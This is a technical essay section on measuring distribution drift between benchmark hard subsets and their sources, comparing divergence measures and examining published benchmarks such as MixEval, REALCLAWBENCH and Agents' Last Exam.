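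Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, shortened benchmarks by never keeping two items with nearby embeddings, and compared the results with random subsets of the same size. The method kept 281 of 1,000 MMLU-Pro items. Mathematics fell from 12.5% of the test to 6.4%, and biology rose from 5.9% to 11.7%. The selected subsets spread their items more evenly over the categories than 92% to 99% of the random subsets, so the more even spread probably came from the method rather than chance. On average, random subsets were slightly better at reproducing the full benchmark's ranking of models.

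Larger subsets make smaller drifts distinguishable from random draws, even when those drifts are harmless. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran drift tests on the handwritten digits of MNIST, expecting its training and test images to be random samples from the same source. The tests instead detected a difference in the sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open and centred in the test set. The chance of so large a difference between two random sets of sixes was below one in a billion, yet it did no harm to a digit classifier. A builder can therefore use the random-draw baseline to check whether drift is real, and the size of the excess over the noise floor to measure how much there is.

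### Fitted Gaussians and the effect of dimension

Clustering throws away the differences between items in the same cluster. One alternative is to describe each set of embeddings by a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with a mean *μ* and a covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how far the cloud spreads in each direction. With *d* numbers per embedding, the divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula:

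$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\frac12\left[\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_p^{-1}\Sigma_q\right)+(\mu_q-\mu_p)^{\top}\Sigma_p^{-1}(\mu_q-\mu_p)-d+\ln\frac{\det\Sigma_p}{\det\Sigma_q}\right]$$

The middle term measures how far the centre has moved, in units of the source's spread. The others measure how the shape has changed.

Small shifts add up across dimensions. Suppose two sets have the same spread, but the second set's mean is shifted from the source's by 0.05 standard deviations in each of 1,000 independent dimensions. In any one dimension the two bell curves overlap by 98%, too much to see a difference on a chart. Each dimension contributes 0.05²/2 = 0.00125 nats, for a total of 1.25 nats. That is eight times the drift in the four-topic example, where law more than doubled its share of the test. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many dimensions or clusters it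 sums over.

The 1.25 nats reflect a real difference, since a classifier that could use all 1,000 dimensions would correctly identify which set an item came from 79% of the time. Dimensions in real embeddings are strongly correlated, so the total for real text would usually be smaller than in this calculation, but it would still depend on the number of dimensions.

The noise floor rises roughly with the square of the embedding dimension. A Gaussian in *d* dimensions has *d*(*d* + 3)/2 quantities to estimate, so a random subset of *n* items has an average divergence from its source of about *d*(*d* + 3)/(4*n*) nats. For 220 items from a much larger source, this is 0.15 nats in 10 dimensions and more than 1 in 30. If the embedding has at least as many dimensions as the subset has items, the determinant of the subset's covariance matrix is zero and the computed divergence is infinite. A builder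 with 220 items and 768-dimensional embeddings therefore has to reduce the dimensions first.

A Gaussian also has only one peak, while the embeddings of a benchmark with several topics have several. The formula would return zero for two sets with the same mean and covariance, even if their topics were quite different. A result above ln(*N/n*) shows that the fitted Gaussians are wrong, because a subset's true drift from its source cannot exceed that value.

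### Nearest neighbours and InfoSynth

It is possible to estimate KL divergence without fitting any shape, from the distances between items. For each item *i* in the subset, let *ρ(i)* be the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the subset and *ν(i)* the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the source. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\approx\frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\nu(i)}{\rho(i)}+\ln\frac{N}{n-1}$$

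Where the subset's items are packed closely compared with the source's, *ρ* is small and the ratio is large. The source has more items, which brings its neighbours closer, and the last term corrects for this.

Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this estimator for the opposite purpose in *InfoSynth*. They generate new programming problems from existing ones and want them to be unlike the originals, so that a model cannot succeed by remembering old problems. They define the novelty of a new benchmark as KL(new ‖ existing), the same quantity that a builder of hard subsets tries to keep low.

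Their procedure embeds each problem statement as 768 numbers, then uses UMAP to reduce the number of dimensions while keeping neighbours together. They recommend 8 to 12 dimensions. All the datasets in a comparison have to go through UMAP in one batch, since separate runs would produce unrelated maps. They set *k* to 4 and average the result over ten runs.

To check that the novelty figure matches what people would expect, Garg and colleagues used 3,511 problems from LeetCode, a site for practising job-interview questions, and three other sets. Measured against MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the similar HumanEval had low novelty, while LeetCode and the harder collection APPS had high novelty. MBPP also had high novelty against LeetCode, but LeetCode's own problems about graphs, strings or hash maps had low novelty against LeetCode as a whole.

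That last comparison produced negative estimates, although a KL divergence is never negative. Garg and colleagues explain that this happens because a subset's items lie close to items in the full set but far from one another, and say that "In practice this never occurs in useful comparisons". But comparing the subset with the full set is the only comparison of interest when testing whether a hard subset resembles its source. If each item counts itself among its neighbours in the source, at distance zero, a random subset scores about −1/(*k* − 1) on average, or −0.33 nats at *k* = 4. Leaving the item out of its own neighbours makes the average about zero. In either case, measuring random subsets in the same way would reveal the bias.

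The generated problems also show that novelty and difficulty do not always increase together. When Garg and colleagues kept the generated variants least similar to the existing problems, the resulting set was easier. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 77% of it, compared with 70% of a set generated from MBPP without that selection. When they asked only for harder variants, o4-mini's score fell to 63%, but the problems were concentrated in fewer topics. Similarly, Larson and Shah's split of movie-review sentences moved the test far from the training data without making the test harder.

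Garg and colleagues present the figures as relative, useful for ranking datasets by their distance from a common reference dataset. UMAP preserves neighbourhoods but distorts larger distances, so the figures in nats apply to the UMAP projection, not the original embeddings. Changing *k* and UMAP's settings shifted every dataset's novelty by about the same amount.

### Average similarity and trained classifiers

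Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, skips the densities altogether. It uses a kernel κ, a function that is 1 for two identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and compares average similarity within the two sets with average similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{\kappa}(\text{subset},\text{subset})+\overline{\kappa}(\text{leftovers},\text{leftovers})-2\,\overline{\kappa}(\text{subset},\text{leftovers})$$

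Each bar stands for an average over pairs of different items. If the two sets come from the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. Rabanser and colleagues set the kernel's width to the median distance between items and use a permutation test to decide whether the result is larger than chance would produce.

MMD has no natural unit, so a score of 0.02 can't be interpreted without the permutation test. It is slow on large corpora because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. Rabanser and colleagues cite theory that such tests lose power in high dimensions, and their MMD test did poorly on raw images.

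A more direct approach is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Rabanser and colleagues train it on half of each set and test it on the other half. If it does significantly better than chance on the held-out items, the sets differ. The two sets need to be the same size, because in the four-topic example a classifier that always answered "leftover" would otherwise be right about 78% of the time.

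The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) points out that the choice of model determines which kinds of drift are detectable, and how strongly. For example, a linear classifier would miss the change if filtering removed the items in the middle of the embedding space and kept those all around it. A more flexible classifier could detect that gap but would need more items to learn from.

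The classifier's output can also give a KL figure. Let *c(x)* be its probability that an item with embedding *x* belongs to the hard subset, after training on the two sets in their natural proportions. Dividing by the overall share *n/N* shows how overrepresented that kind of item is, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\approx\frac1n\sum_{i\in\text{subset}}\ln\frac{c(x_i)}{n/N}$$

This is the topic formula from the previous section, except that it uses a predicted failure rate for each item instead of a measured rate for each topic. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, note that estimating such a density ratio directly is generally more efficient and robust than estimating the two densities separately, which accumulates errors. Logistic regression is a classical way to estimate the ratio directly.

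The builder has to compute *c(x)* for items that the classifier did not train on, because a classifier that has memorised its training items gives each subset item it trained on a probability near 1, which raises the estimate to its ceiling of ln(*N/n*).

Unlike the formulas above, a classifier ranks the items by how typical they are of the hard subset, so a person can read the top twenty and see what has changed. Rabanser and colleagues found the leaning sixes this way.

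### MAUVE

MAUVE combines clustering with both directions of KL. Pillutla and colleagues built it to compare a language model's writing with human writing. They embed 5,000 texts of each kind with GPT-2 Large, cluster the two sets together and count the share of each set in each cluster. They then mix the human shares *P* and the machine shares *Q* in every proportion, $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$, and compute two numbers for each mixture:

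$$\big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\ e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\big)$$

Here *c* is a scaling constant. As λ runs from 0 to 1, these pairs trace a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it. The score is 1 when the two sets of shares are identical and falls towards 0 as they separate. At λ = 1/2 the two divergences average to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so that measure can be computed from a single point on the curve. Because the mixtures include both distributions, the result is finite even when a topic has vanished.

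For a hard subset, the score has the same weaknesses as any divergence computed on cluster shares. One is a noise floor, so even a random subset will score a little below 1. Scores are comparable only when they use the same scaling constant, because the constant changes the result. The score also combines the two kinds of error that the curve shows separately.

### Which measures detect drift best

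Kour, Ackerman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Measuring Tools*, tested eight measures on mixtures whose true order of distance they knew. They took two collections of short texts, such as questions to an online bank and requests to a general assistant, and mixed them in 12 steps, from all of one to all of the other. Steps 2 and 3 should be closer together than steps 1 and 4, since the one interval lies inside the other. The score is the share of such comparisons that a measure gets right. These are the results for five of the measures, with 100 texts in each mixture:

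| Measure | Assistant and banking texts | Flight-booking texts and Yahoo questions |
|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 89% | 98% |
| Word counts (chi-squared) | 85% | 94% |
| Distance between fitted Gaussians (Fréchet) | 81% | 90% |
| Classifier | 70% | 83% |
| Precision and recall | 69% | 47% |

MAUVE was the most accurate on both pairs. Simple word counts, which use no embeddings, came close, but that result is more relevant to mixtures of banking and travel, which use different words, than to a hard subset of one subject. Precision and recall, which measure how much of each set falls within the other's neighbourhoods, did no better than chance on the second pair.

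The measures needed about 1,000 texts to come close to the values they would give for very large samples, and many hard subsets are smaller than that. When the two sets differed in size, the classifier and MAUVE underestimated the distance, while the Fréchet measure overestimated it. Random subsets of the same size as the hard subset have the same bias, which is another reason to compare against them. Kour and colleagues use a related baseline, the average distance between two random samples of the same corpus.

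Measures based on nearest neighbours have a particular problem with hard subsets, because every subset item is also in the source. If a measure uses the distance from each subset item to its nearest neighbour in the source, it will be zero for any subset, however lopsided. Ackerman, Kour and Farchi (2023), in *Characterizing how 'distributional' NLP corpora distance metrics are*, distinguish such local measures from measures of whole distributions. Local measures can be small just because each text has a close neighbour in the other corpus. They can also pick up changes that a distributional measure barely registers, though. When the paper's simulation moved a tenth of the points in one of two matching clouds, the most local measure rose steadily from the smallest movement, while the Fréchet distance hardly changed at first.

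Rabanser and colleagues compared detectors on images, with many kinds of artificial shift in two datasets. Their figures are the share of simulated shifts that each method detected:

| Method | 100 test images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on each output of an ordinary image classifier | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell the sets apart | 21% | 51% | 67% |

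The separate tests were Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which compare two sets of numbers by the largest gap between their cumulative curves. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that testing one dimension at a time, with a strict correction for running many tests, did about as well as testing all dimensions together. The survey of concept drift notes that testing dimensions separately misses changes in only the correlations between them.

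Rabanser and colleagues removed a tenth, half or all of the images in one of the ten classes. Of the shifts they tested, this was the most like a change of topic mix, and it was among the hardest to detect. The best method detected it in 7% of cases with 200 test images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. A moderate shift of topics in text may well be just as hard to detect, so a test on 200 hard items that finds no drift is weak evidence that there is none.

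*Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov and MMD tests on text. Both detected every level of drift the experimenters had introduced. MMD also gave a false positive in one experiment, with embeddings based on word counts. A drift test is only useful if it also finds no drift in a random subset, which is easy to check.

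### Changing the embedding model

*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) found that the choice of embedding model matters far more than the choice of distance formula. It ranked text generators by their distance from real text, using four measures (including MAUVE, the Fréchet distance and MMD) and five embedding models. With the same embedding model, the four measures produced nearly identical rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.97. Changing the embedding model substantially changed the ranks of several generators.

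Embedding models trained for search or semantic similarity put texts on the same topic close together and discard much of the other information. *SOL* (2026) took two sets of 5,000 web documents and shuffled words in one of them. Embeddings from GPT-2 Large, a model trained to predict the next word, changed even when the shuffling was slight. Those from three popular text-embedding models barely changed until it was heavy, which *SOL* counted as a fault because it aimed to detect the shuffling. An embedding that ignores word order may suit a builder checking whether the topics have changed, but it is a poor choice for one who suspects that the filter favours oddly worded questions.

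The evidence is mixed on how much the choice of embedding model affects conclusions. Pillutla and colleagues found that MAUVE can be highly robust to this choice. Garg and colleagues ranked their datasets by novelty using several embedding models and got a similar order each time, although the size of the differences changed. Both compared sets that differ a great deal, such as machine and human writing or beginners' exercises and LeetCode problems. A hard subset and its source are much more alike, so the choice of model could more easily change the result.

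Kjorvezir and colleagues provide evidence closer to that case. They used six embedding models to shorten four benchmarks, then checked whether each subset ranked 66 language models as the full benchmark did, and whether the result held when they repeated the selection with a different random start. With the three large embedding models, 82.5% of the settings passed both checks, compared with 67.4% for the three small ones. The best embedding model reached 88.5% and the worst 60.4%. These figures measure the ranking of language models, not drift, but they show how much the outcome depends on the choice of embedding model.

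The number of dimensions in an embedding matters, as does the model's training. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) tested measures of variety on simulated data in 256 to 4,096 dimensions. Most behaved the same at every size, but average pairwise distance failed the quality bar at 256 and 1,024 dimensions and passed at others. A benchmark builder who switches to an embedding with more dimensions may therefore need to recheck the measure. The simplest precaution is to run the whole procedure, including the random subsets, with two or three unrelated embedding models and report each result.

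Embeddings also carry some information about difficulty. Kjorvezir and colleagues tested pairs of nearby items and found that they tended to share a category and difficulty level but were not interchangeable. Drift in embedding space can therefore come partly from the intended rise in difficulty. To separate this effect from other drift, a builder can measure drift against a random sample of source items matched for difficulty, if the source has enough of them.

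## What benchmark builders found when they checked their subsets

MixEval (2024) limited drift from the source while selecting the 1,000 difficult questions in MixEval-Hard. Other builders have measured drift after selection, or have checked only that models score or rank as they did on the source. Many builders do not include a baseline from random subsets of the same size.

### Hard subsets with and without a limit on drift

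Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) built *MixEval* to resemble what people actually ask while still having answer keys. They trained a model to recognise user queries in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and it found about 2 million. For each query in a sample, they took the item with the closest embedding from a pool of 18 existing benchmarks. The resulting test has 4,000 items, and the best models of early 2024 scored about 88% on it.

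To choose its hard subset, MixEval gave each item a difficulty equal to the sum of the overall accuracies of the models that missed it. If only two models miss an item, with overall accuracies of 90% and 60%, its difficulty is 1.5. MixEval then drew items by exponential tilting on this difficulty and rejected any item that would have pushed the cluster distance between the subset and the full benchmark above a fixed limit. Under this formula, an item that only a strong model misses counts as harder than one that only a weak model misses, so the selection slightly favours items that strong models miss.

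The published shares by source benchmark allow a rough check of how well the limit worked:

| Source benchmark | Share of MixEval | Share of MixEval-Hard | GPT-4o on its MixEval items | GPT-4o on its MixEval-Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 31.2% | 26.6% | 88.0% | 70.3% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 23.1% | 85.4% | 57.1% |
| DROP | 12.4% | 16.7% | 87.9% | 67.5% |
| All others | 35.0% | 33.6% | about 89% | about 64% |
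| Total | 100% | 100% | 87.9% | 64.7% |

With these four groups, the KL divergence of the hard subset from MixEval is 0.011 nats. A random 1,000 of the 4,000 items would average about 0.001, so the drift is real but small. The divergence across individual benchmarks is probably somewhat higher, because the last group merges 15 of them.

Almost none of the fall in GPT-4o's score comes from the change in the mix of groups. If it had kept its MixEval accuracy in each group, the new mix would have lowered its score by 0.1 points, but the score fell by 23.2. The items are harder within every group, which is what a builder of a hard subset wants.

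Ni and colleagues also compared each set's ranking of models with Chatbot Arena's. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.93 for MixEval and 0.96 for MixEval-Hard. With about 30 models, that rise could be chance, but the harder subset's ranking matched Chatbot Arena's at least as closely as its source's did. The order at the top changed, with GPT-4 Turbo leading GPT-4o by 0.9 points on MixEval and trailing it by 2.1 on MixEval-Hard, though neither difference is statistically significant.

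Selecting for difficulty can also change the mix of topics substantially. Ni and colleagues mapped the embeddings of many test sets in two dimensions and found that Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena's users, leans heavily towards technical subjects. They think this comes from how its builders sampled hard prompts.

BigCodeBench-Hard, also from 2024, takes 148 of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench. According to *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), the hard tasks need more than two libraries, have a solution longer than the average of 426 tokens, and have a solve rate below 50% across the models tested. Only the solve rate depends on model results, and none of the three criteria ensures that the subset keeps the benchmark's mix of seven domains.

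The library criterion is mild because tasks in the full benchmark use 2.8 libraries on average, according to *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026). The length criterion guarantees a large drift. If 40% of the source's tasks have longer-than-average solutions, a subset with only such tasks has a KL divergence from the source of ln(1/0.4) = 0.92 nats when tasks are split into long and short. Because this drift is deliberate, reporting it separately from drift in topic shows readers which part of the change is intended.

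*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), another coding benchmark, has a hard split of 51 of its 642 tasks, which its builders chose using model failures and a round of expert audits. OpenAI's Astra and Google's Gemini tie on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of the hard ones and Gemini solves 30. That 16-task difference is 31 points on the hard split and 2.5 points on the full benchmark. Each of the 642 tasks was solved by at least one model, which is good evidence that the hard ones are not broken. But if the builders chose the split from the same runs that they report, a fresh run would probably narrow the gap, because some of Gemini's misses will have been bad luck.

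### Filtering real sessions down to 281 tasks

Some of the clearest published figures for drift come from *REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose builders were trying to preserve the source, not to make it harder. They started with 76,155 sessions in which employees of one organisation used OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model edit files and run commands for its user. They ended with 281 tasks that a program can score, about one for every 270 sessions.

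They measured drift on four axes: the type of task, the number of messages from the user, the number of tools available to the agent and the number of times it called one. These are the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergences, in bits, between each stage and the one before it:

| Stage | Left after it | Task type | User messages | Tools available | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove automatic messages | 40,713 | 0.0009 | 0.0028 | 0.0419 | 0.0027 |
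| Keep clear, safe requests | 6,995 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | 0.0143 | 0.0138 |
| Drop failed or unclear sessions that cannot be verified | 5,260 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 |
| Draft tasks | 414 | 0.0155 | 0.0392 | 0.0326 | 0.0081 |
| Final review | 281 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | 0.0019 |
| Final set against the 76,155 sessions | | 0.0294 | 0.0232 | 0.0448 | 0.0233 |

Every figure is below 0.05 bits, and Lv and colleagues conclude that the filtering preserved the shape of real use. But a divergence near 0.05 bits can accompany a large shift. In the four-topic example, law more than doubled its share of the test, and the JS divergence was 0.055 bits. The divergence of 0.0448 bits in the number of tools could therefore reflect a change nearly as large.

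Chance does not explain the drift either. For small differences, the JS divergence is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so a random sample of 281 sessions, sorted into five task types, would diverge from its source by about 0.003 bits on average. The measured divergence for task type is roughly ten times that. By the same estimate, the final review changed the mix of task types only about as much as deleting 133 tasks at random would have.

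The result also depends on the categories. Lv and colleagues sorted the tasks and sessions into different categories to compare their benchmark with others, and the divergence between the same 281 tasks and the same sessions was then 0.146 bits, five times the earlier figure. To match the source, 27% of the tasks would then have to change category. The divergence from 11,638 later sessions that contributed no tasks was 0.120 bits, so the match does not come merely from comparing the tasks with their own source records.

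One row of the table suggests that the four axes would not reveal a change in difficulty. The third stage dropped 1,735 sessions, a quarter of those remaining, because they had failed or were unclear and had no final state that a program could check. If many of these were failures on hard requests, the pool became easier, yet no axis moved by more than 0.0007 bits.

The number of tool calls comes closest to measuring difficulty because long tasks are often hard, but short tasks can be hard too. One task in the final set is a small repair to a single file to stop an error message from leaking access tokens. Agents failed it in 26 of 44 attempts. Some changed the message but forgot to print a required confirmation, and others lost parts of the file while editing it. This task could look like any other small code repair on all four axes.

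Builders who start from usage logs can't easily measure difficulty in the source, because an agent cannot rerun a session until someone has rebuilt its files and written a scoring program. The logs may still contain signs of difficulty, such as how often the user repeated or corrected a request, and a builder could add one of these as a fifth axis. To correct for drift in task type, Lv and colleagues offer a score that weights each category by its share of real sessions.

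### Checks that use model scores

Scores and rankings change with difficulty, so other builders compare model scores on the subset and the source. When Huang and colleagues cut ChartAct to 300 items, the scores of the eight models used to guide the selection changed by 0.13 percentage points or less on average.

The search built a 300-item subset by repeatedly adding one of the eight items that would most improve the match, chosen at random with a preference for the best. It then tried up to 25,000 random swaps between chosen and unchosen items, keeping only those that improved the match and stopping early after 5,000 failures in a row.

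A random subset of 300 items would have had an average error of about 2 points. The search removed nearly all of that, leaving an error close to the minimum possible. Scores on 300 items move in steps of a third of a point, so the nearest possible score is typically 0.08 points from the true one. This close fit to eight models is weak evidence that the subset would fit a ninth. If a new model's successes were unrelated to those of the eight, its error would be about as large as on a random subset.

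Kjorvezir and colleagues tested a method of this kind on models that had no part in the selection. In each of 20 trials, they randomly split 66 models in half, chose items using one half's responses, and compared the other half's ranking on those items with its ranking on the full benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.971, compared with 0.983 for random subsets of the same size. Selection by model responses beat random selection only when the benchmarks were shortened the most, to about 11 items on average, with a correlation of 0.856 compared with 0.845.

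Their own method, which spaces items out in embedding space, uses no model responses. At mild settings it drops 64% to 82% of a benchmark while the rank correlation stays at 0.97 to 0.98. That sounds impressive until one compares it with random subsets:

| Benchmark | Items kept | Rank correlation | Same, random subsets | Average score error (points) | Same, random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
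| GPQA | 116 of 446 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| IFEval | 200 of 541 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 of 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 332 of 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

Random subsets ranked the models at least as well on all four benchmarks, and their score errors were much smaller. Kjorvezir and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the change in topic mix, which moves all the models' scores in the same direction and so mostly preserves their order.

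A rank correlation across 66 models of very different strength can also be high even when the ranking of the best few changes, and hard subsets exist mainly to separate those few. At the mildest setting, where the average correlation was 0.978, the overlap between the top five models on the subset and on the full benchmark was 0.68. The overlap is the number of models in both lists divided by the number in either, so 0.68 means that about four of the five were the same. Random subsets reached 0.79. The high rank correlations after SMART filtering therefore don't show whether the best models keep their ranks.

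Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *EffiEval*, defend rank correlation as the right test of a subset. They argue that scores fall whenever a builder removes easy items or changes the mix of topics, and that neither change means the subset is bad. They also argue that the choice of items should not depend on how models perform, because this can bias the comparison. This objection applies to all adversarial filtering.

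One method for choosing subsets picks items that together activate as many neurons as possible in one model, usually Llama 3.1 8B. With 100 items from GSM8K and 17 models, the rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.992, against 0.953 for random items, but the average score error was 4.1 points, against 2.9. A subset can therefore be better than a random one at ranking models and worse at reproducing their scores. On the other three benchmarks tested, the gain in rank correlation over random items was 0.012 or less.

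Agents' Last Exam shows how much a single correlation can leave out. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark from projects that professionals had already completed in 55 fields, and published only about 150 of its 1,490 tasks so that developers could not train on the rest. To check whether the public tasks are typical, they ran one agent, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, on the full pool and compared its pass rate in each cluster of fields with its pass rate on the public tasks in that cluster. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of pass rates, which measures how closely they follow a straight line, was 0.89.

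Sun, Han and colleagues conclude that the public subset "faithfully reflects full-pool difficulty across domains". The correlation supports only the claim that clusters that are hard in one set tend to be hard in the other. If the pass rate in every cluster were half as high on the public tasks, the correlation would still be 1. Pass rates were lower on the public tasks in most clusters, because the public set includes the entire hardest tier. The agent passed 13.2% of the public tasks but none of the 38 in that tier. Without those 38, it would have passed about 17%.

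The correlation is also less certain than it looks. If it was calculated from the benchmark's 13 industry clusters, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.97. The public tasks are part of the full pool, which raises the correlation a little. A different agent might also do poorly on different clusters.

The hardest tier also barely separates agents by full passes, because the best agents passed one of its 38 tasks and most passed none. A filter that keeps only tasks every model fails would have the same problem.

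### When the source is unlike real use

A subset that passes all these checks is still only as representative as its source. For example, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* found that the requests in two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, were unlike ordinary chatbot messages. It also measured distances between whole sets of texts, using MMD among other measures. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the users' messages (0.014 to 0.020), so agreement between them doesn't show that either is close to ordinary use.

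The paper reports average similarities but omits one baseline, the similarity between two user messages. People ask chatbots about such varied topics that two random messages may resemble each other no more than a message resembles a benchmark request. The figures do show that the benchmarks cover a much narrower range of topics than ordinary traffic, as expected for a test of harmful requests.

The paper also argues that getting no harmful answers from a model on a benchmark puts no upper limit on how often it gives them in use, unless one assumes some link between the benchmark's requests and real ones. For example, if some kind of request makes up 10% of real traffic but only 0.1% of the requests that a benchmark's builders sampled from, a benchmark of 520 items, the size of AdvBench, would contain none of them 59% of the time. If a builder then filtered that benchmark and preserved its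 topic mix exactly, the hard subset would show no drift from its source but would differ from real traffic in the same way.

Lv and colleagues give comparable figures for agents, measuring how far each benchmark's mix of tasks is from that of their organisation's sessions. The JS divergence is 0.615 bits for SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, and 0.905 for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. For WebArena, which tests agents on websites, it is 1, the maximum, because the benchmark shares no category with the sessions. A hard subset with exactly SWE-bench's mix would also be 0.615 bits from the sessions. The sessions come from one organisation's employees, and a hospital or a school would produce a different mix.

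Even logs from public chatbots differ in the topics they cover. Ni and colleagues found that conversations from the Chatbot Arena website lean more towards technical topics than queries from the wider web, probably because of who visits the site. ShareGPT conversations, which come from ChatGPT's much larger user base, were closer to the web queries.

### What a passed drift check leaves undetected

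A test can resemble real questions and still rank models differently from how people do. BoolQ, whose yes/no questions come from Google searches, overlaps heavily in topic with the web queries that Ni and colleagues collected, yet its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was only 0.37. GSM8K, which contains only school mathematics, reached 0.78. The easy and challenging sets of ARC, a school science test, cover similar topics but differ markedly in how well they agree with Chatbot Arena, which Ni and colleagues attribute to difficulty.

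Embeddings carry little information about how hard an item is. Kjorvezir and colleagues paired each item they had dropped with its nearest neighbour among the items they kept, and measured difficulty as the share of the 66 models that solved an item. Across the four benchmarks, the correlation between neighbours' difficulties was between 0.10 and 0.21. Even at 0.21, a neighbour's difficulty explains about 4% of the variation in an item's own difficulty. A filter can therefore drop the typical items in every region of the embedding space and keep much harder ones, and the divergence between the subset and its source will barely change.

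Wrong answer keys are even harder to see, because a wrong key doesn't change the question's text. In the earlier example, wrong keys made up 3% of the source but 24% of the hard subset. If every topic has the same share of wrong keys and the same failure rate on sound items, topic drift is exactly zero.

Bias against one family of models also doesn't show in the texts. Suppose a source has 20 arithmetic word problems, two on each of ten topics. The two problems on a topic differ only in their numbers, which are round in one and awkward in the other. The filtering model understands every problem but calculates badly, so it solves the ten with round numbers and misses the ten with awkward ones, which become the hard subset.

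Model A is closely related to the filtering model and is only slightly better at arithmetic. Model B, from another developer, writes a short program for every calculation and never gets the arithmetic wrong, but it misreads the problems on four of the topics.

| | Right on the 10 with round numbers | Right on the 10 with awkward numbers | Score on the source | Score on the hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
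| Model A | 10 | 3 | 65% | 30% |
| Model B | 6 | 6 | 60% | 60% |

Model A leads by 5 points on the source and trails by 30 on the hard subset. Each topic makes up 10% of both sets, so the KL and JS divergences between their topic distributions are zero. The embeddings are nearly the same because the paired problems differ only in their digits, so MMD or a trained classifier would have little difference to detect. Running both models on a few of the problems with round numbers would reveal the reversal.
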